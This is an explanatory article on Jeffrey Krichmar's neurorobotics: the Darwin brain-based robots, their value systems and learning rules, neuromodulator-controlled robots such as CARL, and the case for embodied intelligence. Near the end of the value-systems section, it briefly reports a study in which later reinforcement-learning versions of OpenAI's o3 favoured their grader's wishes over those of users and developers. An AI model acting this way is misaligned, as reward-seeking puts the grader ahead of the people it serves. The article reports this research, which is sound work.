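# Jeffrey Krichmar on brain-based robots, value systems and machine consciousness

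## Krichmar, Edelman and the Darwin robots

Jeffrey L. Krichmar is a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Irvine, who builds robots with simulated nervous systems, partly to test theories of the brain and partly to find a better way of making machines that act on their own. His field, neurorobotics, covers any robot whose control is modelled on some aspect of the brain. In *Neurorobotics*, a first-person history of the field, Krichmar (2018) mentions the common view that it began with Grey Walter's "tortoises", pre-digital machines with light sensors, collision detectors and a simple analogue circuit. Krichmar's best-known machines are brain-based devices, a stricter kind of neurorobot that he built with the biologist Gerald Edelman. These are physical robots controlled by a simulated nervous system whose anatomy and dynamics follow those of a real brain.

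Krichmar has argued that a robot needs a value system that imitates the brain's neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that spread widely through the brain and change how neurons respond and learn. He has also argued that anyone who wants to build intelligence should study brain and body together, and he has defended a ten-step plan for a conscious machine that Edelman left unpublished. These ideas all go back to a series of robots named after Charles Darwin.

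Krichmar worked as a software engineer before he studied the brain. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists a bachelor's degree in computer science from 1983, several years at Raytheon writing software for the Patriot missile system, and work on air traffic control at IBM and Loral. In 1997 he earned a doctorate at George Mason University with a computational model of how the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps time and correct movement, controls saccades, the quick jumps of the eyes from one point to another. Late in 1998 he saw a postdoctoral opening at the Neurosciences Institute in La Jolla, California, and thought his industrial experience with real-time systems might be useful there. He joined in 1999 and moved to Irvine in 2008.

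### Edelman's theory and the rules for a robot

Edelman, who directed the institute, had won a Nobel Prize for work in immunology. His theory of the brain resembles the immunologist's account of antibodies, in which a large and varied stock exists first and encounters with the world select from it. In Neural Darwinism, or the theory of neuronal group selection, the stock is made up of groups of neurons. Selection among them begins in development, as the growing brain prunes its connections, and continues through experience in adult life. To explain how separate groups come to act together, Edelman relied on reentry, in which groups of neurons continuously signal each other in both directions at once over many parallel connections. Reentry involves no target, and he distinguished it from feedback, in which a controller compares an output with a target and sends back a correction.

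Krichmar recalls two sayings that linked the theory to the robots. Edelman's reason for giving a brain model a body was that "the brain is embodied, and the body is embedded in the environment." The other saying was that the world is unlabelled, so an animal has to form its own categories of objects through experience. In *Learning in and from Brain-Based Devices* (2007), Edelman explained that the robots were named after Darwin because their brains learn by selection from a repertoire of many different circuits.

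Between 2005 and 2007 the two men turned these ideas into working rules. Krichmar and Edelman (2008), in *Design Principles and Constraints Underlying the Construction of Brain-Based Devices*, a paper they had given at a conference the year before, set six requirements:

- The device has a simulated brain with detailed neuroanatomy and neural dynamics, including the connections between regions.
- It sorts the signals from its sensors into categories without labels or instruction, a process they call perceptual categorization.
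- It has a physical body that moves and senses actively in a real environment.
- It carries out a task, starting from a minimal set of reflexes.
- It has a value system, a part of the simulated brain that signals how much an event matters to the robot and so governs what it learns. "Value" has no moral sense here.
- Its behaviour and neural activity allow comparison with data from animals.

The demand for a real environment was partly practical. When modellers draw an object for a simulated visual system, they have already decided where the object ends and the background begins. A robot looking at something on a wall has to find the edge itself. Real rooms also supply noise and detail that would take a great deal of work to simulate.

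Krichmar and Edelman cared most about the comparison with animals. In *Brain-Based Devices for the Study of Nervous Systems* (2005), they pointed out that physiologists at the time could record from at most a few hundred neurons while an animal performed a task. In a simulated brain, the experimenter can record every unit and connection for as long as the robot runs.

A conventional robot of the period followed rules, or used controllers whose error signals an engineer had specified beforehand. In the interview *Brain based device*, Edelman denied that his own machines were robots, since no logic or program ran them. A program did run them, but it computed the activity of neurons, and the machines' decisions resulted from that activity. A neural network trained on labelled data also learns, but a person has attached the right answer to each training example, and signals usually run one way,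 from an input layer through hidden layers to an output. A brain-based device has connections that run forwards, backwards and sideways, and it learns from what happens after it acts. Its designers still decide which events count as good or bad, so they give it some instruction through the value system, though not through labels.

### Darwin VII

After visiting the laboratory, Fox (2005) reported in *The robot that thinks like you* that the first three Darwins had no real robotic body. Darwin IV had one and learned a conditioning task, and Darwin V learned preferences and could predict the value of objects. Krichmar entered the field with Darwin VII, which he presented at a conference in 2000. Krichmar and Edelman (2002) described it in full in *Machine Psychology*.

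Darwin VII was a wheeled base 16 inches across with a camera, two microphones and a gripper. It moved around a black-floored pen among metal cubes 6 centimetres on a side. Some cubes had stripes on top and conducted electricity well, while others had white blobs and conducted it poorly. The gripper measured the conductivity of whatever it held, and the experimenters treated this as taste, with high conductivity as good. The pairing of stripes with good taste was arbitrary. The cubes also gave off a tone when the robot was near, and the striped ones had a higher tone.

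Edelman (2007), in the supplement to *Learning in and from Brain-Based Devices*, gives the wiring. The simulated nervous system ran on a separate cluster of computers and exchanged signals with the robot by radio. It had 18 areas, 19,556 units and about 450,000 connections. Each unit stood for the average activity of roughly 100 neurons over about 200 milliseconds. That activity, s, was a number between 0 and 1, and the computer updated it by the rule

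s(t+1) = φ( tanh( g·I(t) + ω·s(t) ) )

where I is the weighted input from other units, g is a scaling constant, ω fixes how much of the unit's own past activity persists, and φ sets any result below a threshold to zero. The model therefore leaves out the individual pulses by which real neurons communicate.

The designers built in three behaviours: drive forward, back away from the walls, and close the gripper on anything inside it. A fixed tracking circuit also steered the robot towards bright objects. The camera image went to an early visual area whose units responded to short horizontal lines, short vertical lines or blobs. Modifiable connections led from there to a higher area representing the inferotemporal cortex, which responds differently to different categories of object. Each kind of block came to evoke its own pattern of activity in this higher area.

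This higher area had connections to two motor areas, one for approach and one for avoidance, but at first they were too weak to produce a movement. Only taste could trigger one, through fixed connections. When the gripper closed on a block, the taste units activated the matching motor area and also the value system, whose diffuse signal controlled how much the active connections changed in strength. After enough tastings, the sight of stripes alone made the approach area more active than the avoidance area by the required margin of 0.3, and the robot approached the block. It backed away when it saw blobs.

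The group trained seven "subjects" with the same body and gross anatomy but different random fine wiring. After ten good blocks and ten bad ones, they responded correctly more than 90 per cent of the time, and Edelman reports that by then vision alone triggered the responses. The subjects could also relearn after the experimenters switched which blocks tasted good.

Krichmar and Edelman also obtained second-order conditioning in Darwin VII. In first-order conditioning, an animal learns that a cue such as a tone predicts food. In second-order conditioning, a new cue that has been paired only with the tone, never with the food, comes to have the same effect. Darwin VII could learn this way because its visual and auditory areas had modifiable connections to the value system as well as to the motor areas. Once a cue could activate the value system, as taste did at first, it could attach value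 to another cue. In the talk abstract *Machine psychology*, Krichmar called this a transfer of value from one sensory system to another and counted it among the main lessons of the robot.

Edelman described this learning as "without a priori instruction", which is somewhat overstated given the robot's wiring. The designers had built detectors for lines and blobs into the early visual area, and those were the features that distinguished the blocks. The robot learned from experience to group these features into categories and to link categories to actions. This learning was real but modest, and Fox, a journalist, exaggerated in saying that the robot had mastered the abilities of an 18-month-old baby.

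The differences between the seven subjects bear more directly on Neural Darwinism, because a theory of selection from a varied stock leads one to expect them. All seven developed similar responses to the categories, but each showed a highly individual pattern of changes in its connections. Fox adds that different robots could recruit entirely different sets of neurons to recognise the same object.

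### Darwin X and Darwin XI

Darwin VII did not record the order of events. To model memory for sequences of events, the group turned to the hippocampus. People who lose this structure on both sides of the brain can still recall events from early life but cannot form lasting memories of new events, and rats need it to find their way by landmarks. The usual test for rats is the Morris water maze, a tank of milky water with a platform just below the surface. The rat swims until it finds the platform, and on later trials it uses cues on the surrounding walls to swim there directly.

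Darwin X did the same task without water. The experimenters hung strips of coloured paper on the walls of a black enclosure 16 feet by 14, and laid a 24-inch disc of reflective black paper on the black floor. The robot's camera could not pick out the disc, but an infrared sensor detected it when the robot was on top of it, which activated the value system. The simulated brain had 50 areas, about 90,000 units and 1.4 million connections. It had separate streams for what the camera saw, where it saw it and which way the robot was heading. These streams met in the entorhinal cortex, the main route into the hippocampus.

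At regular intervals the robot stopped and looked in three directions: straight ahead, 60 degrees to the left and 60 degrees to the right. For each heading h the computer averaged the activity M(h) of a motor area, and then chose among the three at random with probabilities

p(h) = exp(40·M(h)) / Σ exp(40·M(h′))

where the sum in the denominator runs over all three headings. The factor of 40 makes the choice sharp. A heading with an activity 0.05 higher than another's is about seven times as likely to win, so a slight preference in the simulated brain is enough to turn the robot, while the element of chance keeps it exploring.

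Nine subjects, again with the same body but different fine wiring, each had 16 trials from four starting points. The median time to find the disc fell from 532 seconds over the first four trials to 224 seconds over the last four. When the experimenters removed the disc, a trained Darwin X searched mostly where it had been, as a trained rat does.

During this exploration, some units in the simulated hippocampus came to respond only when the robot was in one part of the enclosure. In rats, such neurons are called place cells. "They just emerged from the model," Krichmar told Fox. The designers had not given the network a map, but they had built in a sense of direction, with 360 units that computed the robot's heading from the turning of its wheels. They had also adjusted the three input streams to have equal influence. The model's version of the theta rhythm, an oscillation that runs at several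 cycles a second in a rat, took about two and a half seconds per cycle because the computers could go no faster. Darwin X shows that this kind of wiring, with these cues and a value signal, is enough to produce place cells and a remembered goal. It does not show whether a rat's place cells arise in the same way, and other groups were steering robots with different hippocampal models in the same years.

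The group learned more by tracing causes, which no one could have done in a rat. In *Characterizing Functional Hippocampal Pathways in a Brain-Based Device*, Krichmar, Nitz and colleagues (2005) used a method called backtrace. The experimenter picks one unit at one moment, lists the units whose signals contributed to its firing, then lists the units that contributed to those, and so on back to the sensors. In companion work, the group used Granger causality, a statistical test of whether one area's past activity helps predict another's activity.

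The question was which pathway signals took to CA1, the part of the hippocampus containing the place cells under study. The trisynaptic pathway runs from the entorhinal cortex to CA1 through the dentate gyrus and CA3, while the perforant pathway runs there directly. Darwin X relied more on the trisynaptic pathway while learning new places and routes, and more on the perforant pathway when recalling familiar ones. Place cells influenced by the trisynaptic pathway were also more selective for location, while those influenced by the perforant pathway were prevalent and crucial to the robot's behaviour.

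Physiologists can test this claim about brains, and only a model with both pathways could have produced it. Krichmar and Edelman cite a 2002 rodent experiment by Brun and colleagues, which identified a functional role for the direct pathway in recognising places. Because the experiment came three years before the Darwin X results, it shows that the robot's results match the animal findings but doesn't confirm a prediction. The division of labour between learning and recall also goes further than the role Brun and colleagues identified.

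Backtrace also showed that a very large number of paths could lead a single unit to fire. Edelman called this degeneracy, the ability of different structures to produce the same output. Krichmar finds it in the robots at several levels. All nine Darwin X subjects solved the maze, but some went straight to the disc and others bounced off walls on the way. When one subject passed through the same place on the same heading in two trials, a different set of neurons led the same place cell to fire each time.

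Edelman suggested that degeneracy might also be common in the networks of living animals. He may well be right, but the robots are weak evidence for it. A large network with random fine wiring, many overlapping connections and noisy sensors will have several ways to produce most outcomes, whether or not it resembles a brain.

Darwin XI extended the point to whole senses. It used the same platform, with artificial whiskers, a compass and a laser range finder added, and ran in a plus-shaped maze. It started from the east or west arm, felt its way along the wall to the crossing and chose an exit, and was rewarded if it chose correctly. Across four subjects, the group recorded 2,304 units in CA1. Of these, 303 responded to a place regardless of the journey, and 384 did so only on particular journeys. Some of the journey-dependent units fired in the goal arm only if the robot had come from a certain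 start, and others fired in the start arm only before it went on to a certain goal, so their activity carried information about where the robot had been or was about to go. Krichmar and Edelman considered the roughly even split between journey-independent and journey-dependent units similar to one that Ferbinteanu and Shapiro had reported in rats in 2003.

When the experimenters then disabled one or more of Darwin XI's senses, its behaviour and place cells remained stable. *Design Principles for Neurorobotics* (Krichmar and Hwu, 2022) attributes this result to Darwin X, but the whiskers and laser it lists belong to Darwin XI. The result supports the view that spatial memory can draw on several senses without depending on any single one. It is a weaker argument for copying the brain, since an ordinary navigation program that combines four sensors can also keep working after losing one.

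### Why so many neurons

When Krichmar gave talks on Darwin VII, someone in the audience would always ask why it needed so many neurons when a far smaller network could produce the same behaviour. He concedes that the questioners had good examples. Dario Floreano and colleagues had used evolutionary algorithms to develop small networks that steered robots through mazes or predator-prey contests. Passive walking machines walked on two legs with little or no control, relying on the mechanics of their legs.

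Part of his reply is that, in practice, a model that keeps the brain's pathways needs many units whether the task is hard or easy. One of the group's models of the visual cortex needed a unit at every camera pixel, or small patch of the image, for each colour contrast and each line orientation. A comparable model for whiskers was about a tenth the size because whiskers provide less sensory input.

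The rest of Krichmar's reply concerns anatomy. Edelman would ask his staff what they considered the most important feature of the brain if they had to pick one. Krichmar's colleague Eugene Izhikevich said the neuron, while Krichmar always said anatomy. He reasons that a brain can work over a wide range of neural dynamics, but a stroke that destroys one key area can leave a person in a vegetative state. The finding about the two hippocampal pathways is his best example, because a small network evolved to solve the maze would have had no trisynaptic pathway to trace.

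This seems right as a defence of the robots as scientific instruments, but it does not answer an engineer's version of the objection. The Darwin VII and Darwin X experiments do not show that the extra neurons made the robots better at finding a hidden disc or avoiding bad blocks. The reported results compare the robots with animals and with the same robots before training, but not with a smaller network on the same task.

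Krichmar observed in 2018 that the question of size no longer came up. Deep neural networks had made large networks fashionable, and new chips could run them on little power. But deep networks grew large without copying any animal's anatomy, so their success is evidence for building large networks but not for his answer to Edelman.

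## Value systems and neuromodulators as the source of a robot's goals

The Darwin robots could learn what to approach and what to avoid because their designers gave them a value system. Krichmar recalls that in Edelman's theory, value systems link signals from the environment to groups of neurons and so select the behaviour that matters for survival. He has since argued more generally that a robot that must act unsupervised needs built-in signals of what matters, and that designers can model these signals on the neuromodulatory systems of vertebrates.

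In *Neurobiologically Inspired Self-Monitoring Systems*, Chiba and Krichmar (2020) make the strongest form of the claim that robots need innate values. Animals do not have to learn that noxious stimuli are bad, and they have innate preferences for certain foods. A new robot needs something similar to last long enough to learn anything else. The innate values of the Darwin robots let them explore without catastrophic failure and learn which sights and sounds predicted good or bad events. "Without innate values, such learning would not be possible," they write. This is persuasive for a machine working far from help. Its builders cannot list every situation in advance, so it needs a way to tell which events deserve a response and which outcomes are worth remembering.

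Krichmar and Röhrbein (2015), in *Value and Reward Based Learning in Neurorobots*, describe value as a cue's salience, or importance to the agent, and add that curiosity, harm, novelty and uncertainty can all carry a value signal. They also call a value system a basic assumption about what is good and bad for the agent. These two descriptions are not quite the same, since a sudden noise can be salient before the agent knows whether it is good or bad. Krichmar's later models use different neuromodulators for salience and for whether something is good or bad.

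### The learning rule

The idea that value should control learning in this way goes back to a simulation by Edelman's group. In *Value-dependent selection in the brain*, Friston, Tononi and colleagues (1994) argued that neuromodulatory systems suit this role because they respond to cues that evolution has made important, and because their response spreads widely through the brain, allowing any circuit active at the time to change its connections. The group called this built-in response innate value. Their model learned to direct its gaze at an object, and it learned better when the connections into the value system could also change, because neutral cues then acquired value. Darwin VII's second-order conditioning used the same mechanism.

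Edelman gives the rule for Darwin X, the robot that learned to find a hidden disc. After each step of the simulation, the strength c of a connection from unit j to unit i changes by

Δc = η · s_i · s_j · BCM(s_i) · TD − ε · (c − c₀)

The supplement prints the equation without s_j, but its text makes the change depend on the activity of both units, so the term belongs there. The symbols are:

- s_j and s_i, the activities of the sending and receiving units, each between 0 and 1.
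- η, the learning rate.
- BCM(s_i), a function named after Bienenstock, Cooper and Munro. It is negative when the receiving unit's activity is below a threshold θ and positive above it, where it equals (k/6) · tanh(6(s_i − θ)), with k a constant. The threshold itself drifts with the unit's recent activity.
- TD, the value signal.
- ε, the rate at which the connection slips back towards its starting strength, c₀.

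When the robot is on the disc, TD equals 1 minus the value system's activity one theta cycle earlier. An unexpected disc therefore gives a TD near 1, and a fully expected one gives a TD near 0. Hitting a wall makes TD negative unless the value system was already very active. At other times, TD is the change in the value system's activity over the cycle.

As an illustration, suppose s_i = 0.8, s_j = 0.9, θ = 0.3, k = 1, η = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, and a connection has grown from its starting value of 0.20 to 0.25. BCM(0.8) is about 0.166. If the robot has just driven onto the disc unexpectedly, TD = 1 and the change is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.166 × 1 − 0.01 × 0.05, or about +0.059, which raises the connection to 0.309. With the value signal off, TD = 0, the first term vanishes, and the connection falls to 0.2495 even though both units are just as active. If the value system had already been at 0.8 when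 the robot arrived, TD would be 0.2 and the connection would gain only about 0.011.

Darwin VII used a cruder signal than Darwin X, which amplified learning for nine simulation steps after a taste and peaked after a delay of about a second. Darwin X used a temporal-difference rule, a standard reinforcement learning method in which a program learns from the difference between successive predictions of reward. Edelman describes Darwin X's rule as a neural implementation of that method. Value systems and reinforcement learning were therefore not mutually exclusive in the early robots, since Darwin X combined them.

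### Four neuromodulators and two kinds of release

In 2008 Krichmar proposed a broader framework, in which neuromodulators also change what an agent does from moment to moment. He restated it in a 2012 paper (opening page shown in the slides Krichmar, 2015, *Cognitive Anteater Robotics Laboratory (CARL)*). Dopamine signals predicted reward and "wanting". Serotonin governs stress, social interaction and how much risk an animal will take, and it partly opposes dopamine. Acetylcholine and noradrenaline handle attention and uncertainty. In Chiba and Krichmar's account, acetylcholine tracks expected uncertainty, as with a cue known to be unreliable, while noradrenaline tracks unexpected uncertainty, as when the rules have changed.

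The framework also distinguishes between phasic and tonic release of a neuromodulator. In phasic release, the neurons that release it fire a brief burst in response to an event. The burst strengthens incoming sensory signals, and the inhibition between competing options, relative to the signals already circulating in the cortex. The option with the best sensory support then wins quickly, and the animal acts decisively. Tonic release is the steady background level. Without a burst, the options compete less strongly and behaviour varies more, which lets the animal explore.

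McClure, Gilzenrat and Cohen (2005) had already modelled part of this in *An exploration-exploitation model based on norepinepherine and dopamine activity*, which simulated a task in which the rewarded target kept switching. High tonic and low phasic noradrenaline produced more varied responses, and the reverse favoured sticking with what worked. It is less settled which chemical matters most. *Dopaminergic Control of the Exploration-Exploitation Trade-Off via the Basal Ganglia* (2012) represents the trade-off as a single number that narrows or widens the differences between the odds of each action. The factor of 40 played the same role when Darwin X chose a heading. The paper cites Krichmar for the general idea that neuromodulators encode this number, but points to growing evidence that dopamine does so when an animal selects an action, and that noradrenaline does something similar for attention.

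Krichmar's later work makes it harder to assign each neuromodulator a single job. In *Neuromodulatory Systems and Their Interactions*, Avery and Krichmar (2017) stress that the four systems act on each other directly and indirectly, so it is difficult to understand the effects when one fails. They also write that dopamine alone is involved in nearly every aspect of brain function. Chiba and Krichmar say that serotonin typically contributes to feelings of well-being and safety, but that the neurons producing it trigger escape under high threat and freezing under lower threat. An engineer who wants a "risk" signal can copy one of these effects, but would be leaving out serotonin's other roles in the brain.

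### CARL and the "anxious" robot

Krichmar first tried the framework on CARL, a robot he built at Irvine with Brian Cox, a former Hollywood animatronics engineer. *I, CARL* (UCI School of Social Sciences, 2008) describes the robot nodding its head, looking at objects and chasing moving lights across a "disco floor". Cox and Krichmar published the work in 2009 and argued for using neuromodulation to control robots. By that November, according to *CARL and the Brain* (New University, 2009), CARL's simulated brain had systems for rewarding and punishing signals, and the group planned to add others for focus and uncertainty. Colleagues in San Diego were still recording from the corresponding neurons in animals.

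CARL's model was neurobiologically detailed, but Krichmar wanted a minimal controller for the next robots that an engineer could reuse. In *A neurorobotic platform to test the influence of neuromodulatory signaling*, Krichmar (2013) put one on an iRobot Create, a programmable relative of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, with a laser range finder and a netbook on top. The network had only twelve neurons. Three neurons registered events, which could be an object, a bright light or a bump. One represented dopamine, one serotonin, and three acetylcholine and noradrenaline together. The other four each represented a ready-made behaviour, and the robot carried out the behaviour of the most active one if its activity passed 0.67.

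The robot's wiring determined its values. An object excited the dopamine neuron, which favoured driving into the open or approaching the object, behaviours Krichmar labelled "curious". Light excited the serotonin neuron, which favoured following the wall or finding the docking station, behaviours he labelled "anxious". A bump excited both neurons. Serotonin inhibited dopamine, but not the other way round. The acetylcholine and noradrenaline neurons responded less and less to repeated events, so the robot came to ignore constant bumping. In the 2012 version, damage to this filtering made the robot react to everything and constantly switch behaviour.

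Krichmar modelled the experiment on the open-field test, which researchers use to measure anxiety in rodents. A mouse in an unfamiliar arena first keeps to its nest or the walls and later crosses the middle. The robot's 3.7-square-metre plywood arena had a docking station in one corner for a nest, and a cardboard column and picture in the centre. Each run lasted 240 seconds in the dark, except for 10 seconds of light about halfway through, which served as the stressful event.

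Dopamine and serotonin each had a tonic, or background, level L. An event that passed the attention filter multiplied L by 1.25. Otherwise L moved towards 1 by (1 − L)/τ on each cycle of about a second. If no other event passes the filter, half of any excess is gone in about 34 seconds with τ = 50 and about 104 seconds with τ = 150, while with τ = 1 all of it is gone on the next cycle. Krichmar changed τ in four conditions. In two more, he cut connections from the simulated frontal cortex that normally quieted a neuromodulator once the robot had dealt with the event. He ran each condition five times.

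| Condition | Change to the model | Behaviour after the light |
|---|---|---|
| Control | τ = 50 for both | Stayed near walls and dock for 50 seconds; by 100 seconds spent over half its time crossing the centre or investigating the object |
| High serotonin | Serotonin τ = 150 | "Anxious" for the rest of the run |
| Low serotonin | Serotonin τ = 1 | Brief retreat, then more exploration than control |
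| High dopamine | Dopamine τ = 150 | Retreated, but explored more than control |
| Low dopamine | Dopamine τ = 1 | More "anxious" than control |
| Frontal brake on serotonin cut | τ = 50 for both | "Anxious" for the rest of the run |
| Frontal brake on dopamine cut | τ = 50 for both | More exploration, but some retreat remained |

Krichmar compares the control runs with mice that move from nest to walls to centre. He compares the high-serotonin runs with mice lacking a receptor that normally restrains serotonin neurons; those mice spent less time in the centre. The comparisons are qualitative, and in one of them the robot did the opposite of the animals. Lowering serotonin through diet made rats more anxious in the open field, but lowering it in the robot made it bolder. Krichmar suggests that the diet lowers serotonin by only about 40 per cent in rats, compared with 80 to 90 per cent in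 people, and that a smaller change to τ might resolve the difference.

Much of the result was built into the settings. The robot began each run with tonic serotonin at 2 and dopamine at 1, which predicts early caution and later boldness. The frontal cuts are more informative, because removing the inhibition of serotonin had a much larger effect than removing the inhibition of dopamine. Krichmar offers this as a prediction that the system for avoiding harm restrains curiosity. But the difference probably arises because he let serotonin inhibit dopamine and not the reverse. He says that the anatomy leaves the direction open and that he had practical reasons for his choice, including the need to decide how the robot should respond to a bump. The experiment shows well that a few global signals can switch a robot smoothly between modes, but it is a weak test of what serotonin does in a mouse.

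Jinwei Xing, Xinyun Zou and Krichmar applied the idea to an outdoor robot in 2020, using serotonin as a model for patience. Changing the level of patience changed how long the robot kept searching for a desired location. The robot used deep reinforcement learning to follow sidewalks where satellite positioning was poor. Here the neuromodulator was an adjustable setting on a conventional learning system, which may be the most practical form of the proposal.

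### Who decides what is good

In each of these robots, a person decided what counted as good. Darwin VII's preference for blocks that conducted electricity well was arbitrary, and a bad block did the robot no harm. Krichmar accepts that values are built in and sees this as something the robots share with animals, whose innate preferences come from evolution. But evolution selected those preferences because they helped animals survive and reproduce, while Darwin VII's preference was not selected for any such benefit. In the 2012 paper, he complained that a fitness function specified by the designer constrains evolutionary robots, and the same complaint applies to a value system specified by the designer.

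Krichmar's self-monitoring proposal with Chiba partly answers this, because it ties value to the machine's own condition. They describe three levels of control. At the bottom are reflexes and sensors that process their own signals. In the middle are homeostasis, which holds a quantity such as temperature at a set point, and allostasis, which anticipates a need and moves the set point. Planning is at the top. As an example of allostasis, a person under long stress may produce less thyroid hormone, which lowers the metabolic rate but somewhat impairs short-term memory. A robot might likewise seek power, idle to save energy or accept worse performance when damaged. Neuromodulatory value systems would help maintain this balance, and a burst of simulated noradrenaline could clear a memory that no longer fits the situation.

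Values of this kind are less arbitrary than a value based on the taste of a block, because a robot that doesn't recharge its battery will stop working. Its builders still choose the set points and decide how much the robot's survival should count relative to its task. Some of the examples don't need a brain-like design, since an ordinary computer also shuts down when it overheats.

The second objection is that simpler methods may do as well. Krichmar replied in 2012 that robots controlled by reinforcement learning follow expected reward and do not address attention, novelty or risk. That is a fair criticism of a learner with one fixed reward, but designers can add reward terms for these. The collection that Krichmar and Röhrbein introduce includes a humanoid robot, the iCub, that used curiosity as an internal reward. The 2013 experiment did not test another controller on the same task. The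 open-field pattern also does not require dopamine or serotonin. A simulation in *Drive competition underlies effective allostatic orchestration* produced it from two competing drives, a need for security that ran down quickly and a need for arousal that ran down slowly. Over 50 runs, the agent kept returning home, followed the walls and only occasionally crossed the centre.

Some theorists doubt that value should be a separate signal. In *What is value*, Friston, who had led the 1994 simulation, and his coauthors Adams and Montague (2012) defined value as evidence for an agent's internal model of the world, so that a goal becomes a prior belief about the states the agent will occupy. A robot's designer would still have to choose those prior beliefs. New recordings also complicate the idea of one shared signal. In *Embodied reinforcement learning in the primate cortico-basal ganglia system*,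 Giarrocco and Averbeck (2026) had monkeys learn which images brought reward. They found that neurons in eight brain regions represented value in largely different ways depending on whether the monkeys responded with their eyes or an arm. A diffuse chemical signal could still teach both the eye and arm systems, but the result suggests that what the brain learns from such a signal depends on the movement involved.

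A last difficulty is that a value signal does not determine what a learner ends up pursuing. Darwin X's reward came from the disc, yet after the disc was removed, the trained robot still searched the place where it had been. This was sensible, and it is also what acquired value should produce, because a cue that once predicted reward becomes something to seek. A comparison that Krichmar does not draw is with OpenAI's o3 model. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues took versions of o3 from successive stages of reinforcement learning and taught them that their grader wanted one thing and their users or developers wanted another. Later versions favored the grader's preference more.

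## Whether intelligence needs a brain-like design and a body

Krichmar thinks an intelligent machine needs more than a value system. In his 2018 history of neurorobotics, he argued that anyone who wants a "truly cognitive system" must study the brains and bodies of animals and take inspiration from both. He admitted that discussions of this point sometimes get heated, since some people do not see it as a requirement. He answered that biological intelligence is "an existence proof and currently our only working model."

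### The 2018 argument

Deep neural networks had by then beaten people at certain tasks, and Krichmar called it an exciting time for the field. He still thought that the approach worked only in limited domains, often needed long and specific training, and might never produce many of the behaviours that people take for granted. Jeff Hawkins, a computer engineer who works on theories of the cortex, had argued in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2017 that intelligent systems must have three features of the brain. Krichmar adopted these and added the last two on this list:

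- Learning by rewiring: an animal learns quickly, a little at a time and throughout its life.
- Sparse representation: the brain has little energy to spare, so it encodes information with few active neurons.
- Embodiment: sensing and movement work together throughout the system.
- Value systems: the animal picks out what matters around it and responds appropriately.
- Prediction: the animal uses past experience to do better in future.

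Krichmar wanted future robots to combine all five and to show that their behaviour carried over to new tasks and longer periods. He said that he and other researchers had concentrated on one brain area or one behaviour at a time, and had focused mostly on the brain even though they stressed its coupling with the body and environment.

Two claims are mixed together here. The stronger is that a machine cannot be intelligent without a body, which follows if embodiment is on a list of things intelligent systems must have. The weaker is that building robots modeled on the brain is the best route to intelligence. Krichmar makes the weaker claim in the same article when he calls neurorobotics "the ideal methodology". Elsewhere he usually makes that claim or a milder one. In UCI's *The Brain and Robotics*, he calls brain simulations in robots "a powerful tool" for studying the brain and developing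 smarter robots. In *Design Principles for Neurorobotics*, he and his former student Tiffany Hwu wrote only that brain-inspired principles could lead to better robots, and suggested combining them with deep learning.

The existence proof supports the weaker claim much better than the strong one. Animals show that a brain in a body can produce intelligence, but not that nothing else can. When there is only one working example and no way to tell which of its parts are essential, it makes sense to copy a lot of it, though the case for doing so weakens once there is a second example.

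### How a body can do a controller's work

The best evidence for embodiment comes from walking. A conventional humanoid robot such as Honda's Asimo computes and drives the movement of its joints throughout each step. A passive walker has no motor or controller. The lengths, masses and joints of its legs make them swing like pendulums, so gravity keeps it walking down a gentle slope. Engineers at Cornell added small motors to this design so that it could walk on level ground.

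*Design Principles for Neurorobotics* reports that Asimo uses 3.23 units of energy per unit of weight and distance walked, while the Cornell robot and a human each use 0.20. A 50-kilogram machine walking one kilometre would therefore use about 1.6 megajoules at Asimo's rate and about 0.1 at the Cornell robot's. The comparison favours the Cornell robot, which could do little except walk. Krichmar and Hwu accept that body mechanics cannot produce a full range of natural behaviour, but they argue that a well-designed body leaves the nervous system free to plan, predict and correct errors.

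Rolf Pfeifer and Josh Bongard called this morphological computation. Pfeifer's laboratory in Zurich had a four-legged robot "puppy" with only a small neural network. Its gait came mainly from its springy hips and knees and the friction of its feet, which the builders covered with a material made for skis. A body can also help with perception. A vision program has trouble telling a toy block from a table of similar colour. In an experiment by Fitzpatrick and Metta, a robot moved its hand until it hit the block by chance, and the block's sudden movement made it stand out from the table.

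The Neurosciences Institute used the same idea in a soccer robot built on a Segway, a two-wheeled self-balancing scooter. The robot was large and cumbersome, and its camera and infrared sensors refreshed slowly, so a fast ball bounced off before it could react. After much trial and error, the team fastened plastic tubing around the body like a hula hoop. The tubing trapped the ball long enough for the sensors to find it and the robot to move it into the kicking mechanism.

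The robot beat Carnegie Mellon's team in all five of their games. This is among the few direct contests between one of the group's machines and a rival's. Because the robot also used conventional programs and the hoop, the games cannot show how much its simulated nervous system contributed to the wins.

All of these examples concern physical tasks. The strong claim holds only if bodies also matter for thinking that involves no movement. Krichmar and Hwu say that even functions that seem purely mental have a basis in the body. They cite the philosopher Shaun Gallagher, who argues that people understand one another through bodily interaction and not by running an internal simulation. Even if Gallagher is right about people, it doesn't follow that a machine needs a body to reason.

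### The 2022 principles

Krichmar and Hwu took many of their principles from Pfeifer and Bongard's book *How the Body Shapes the Way We Think* and added others from neuroscience. They sorted the principles into three groups.

| Group | Principles |
|---|---|
| Embodiment and reactions | A body suited to its surroundings; cheap design; close links between sensing and movement; degeneracy; many processes running in parallel and responding to events |
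| Adaptive behaviour | Learning and memory; value systems; prediction |
| Behavioural trade-offs | Reward or punishment; vigour or withdrawal; expected or unexpected uncertainty; exploring or exploiting; foraging or defending; stress or calm; company or solitude |

The first group covers what an animal does in the moment, often without involving its brain. The second covers what it learns over its life. The third covers choices between conflicting needs. Neuromodulators and hormones regulate many of these choices. The three groups require less anatomical detail than the rules Krichmar and Edelman set for brain-based devices, and they emphasize the body more. Hwu and Krichmar's textbook *Neurorobotics* (MIT Press, 2022) adds the background students need in neuroscience and learning rules, and worked examples from navigation, child development and social robots.

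The group's memory experiment is a good test of the second set. Artificial neural networks are prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which learning a new task wipes out an old one. Hwu, Kashyap and Krichmar (2020) gave a Toyota Human Support Robot a model of two brain regions. In the simulated prefrontal cortex, each neuron stood for a schema, meaning a familiar setting and the things that belong in it. The simulated hippocampus tied each object to a schema and a location. Simulated neuromodulators signalled novelty and familiarity, so the network added new objects to an existing schema in a familiar setting and started a new schema in an unfamiliar one.

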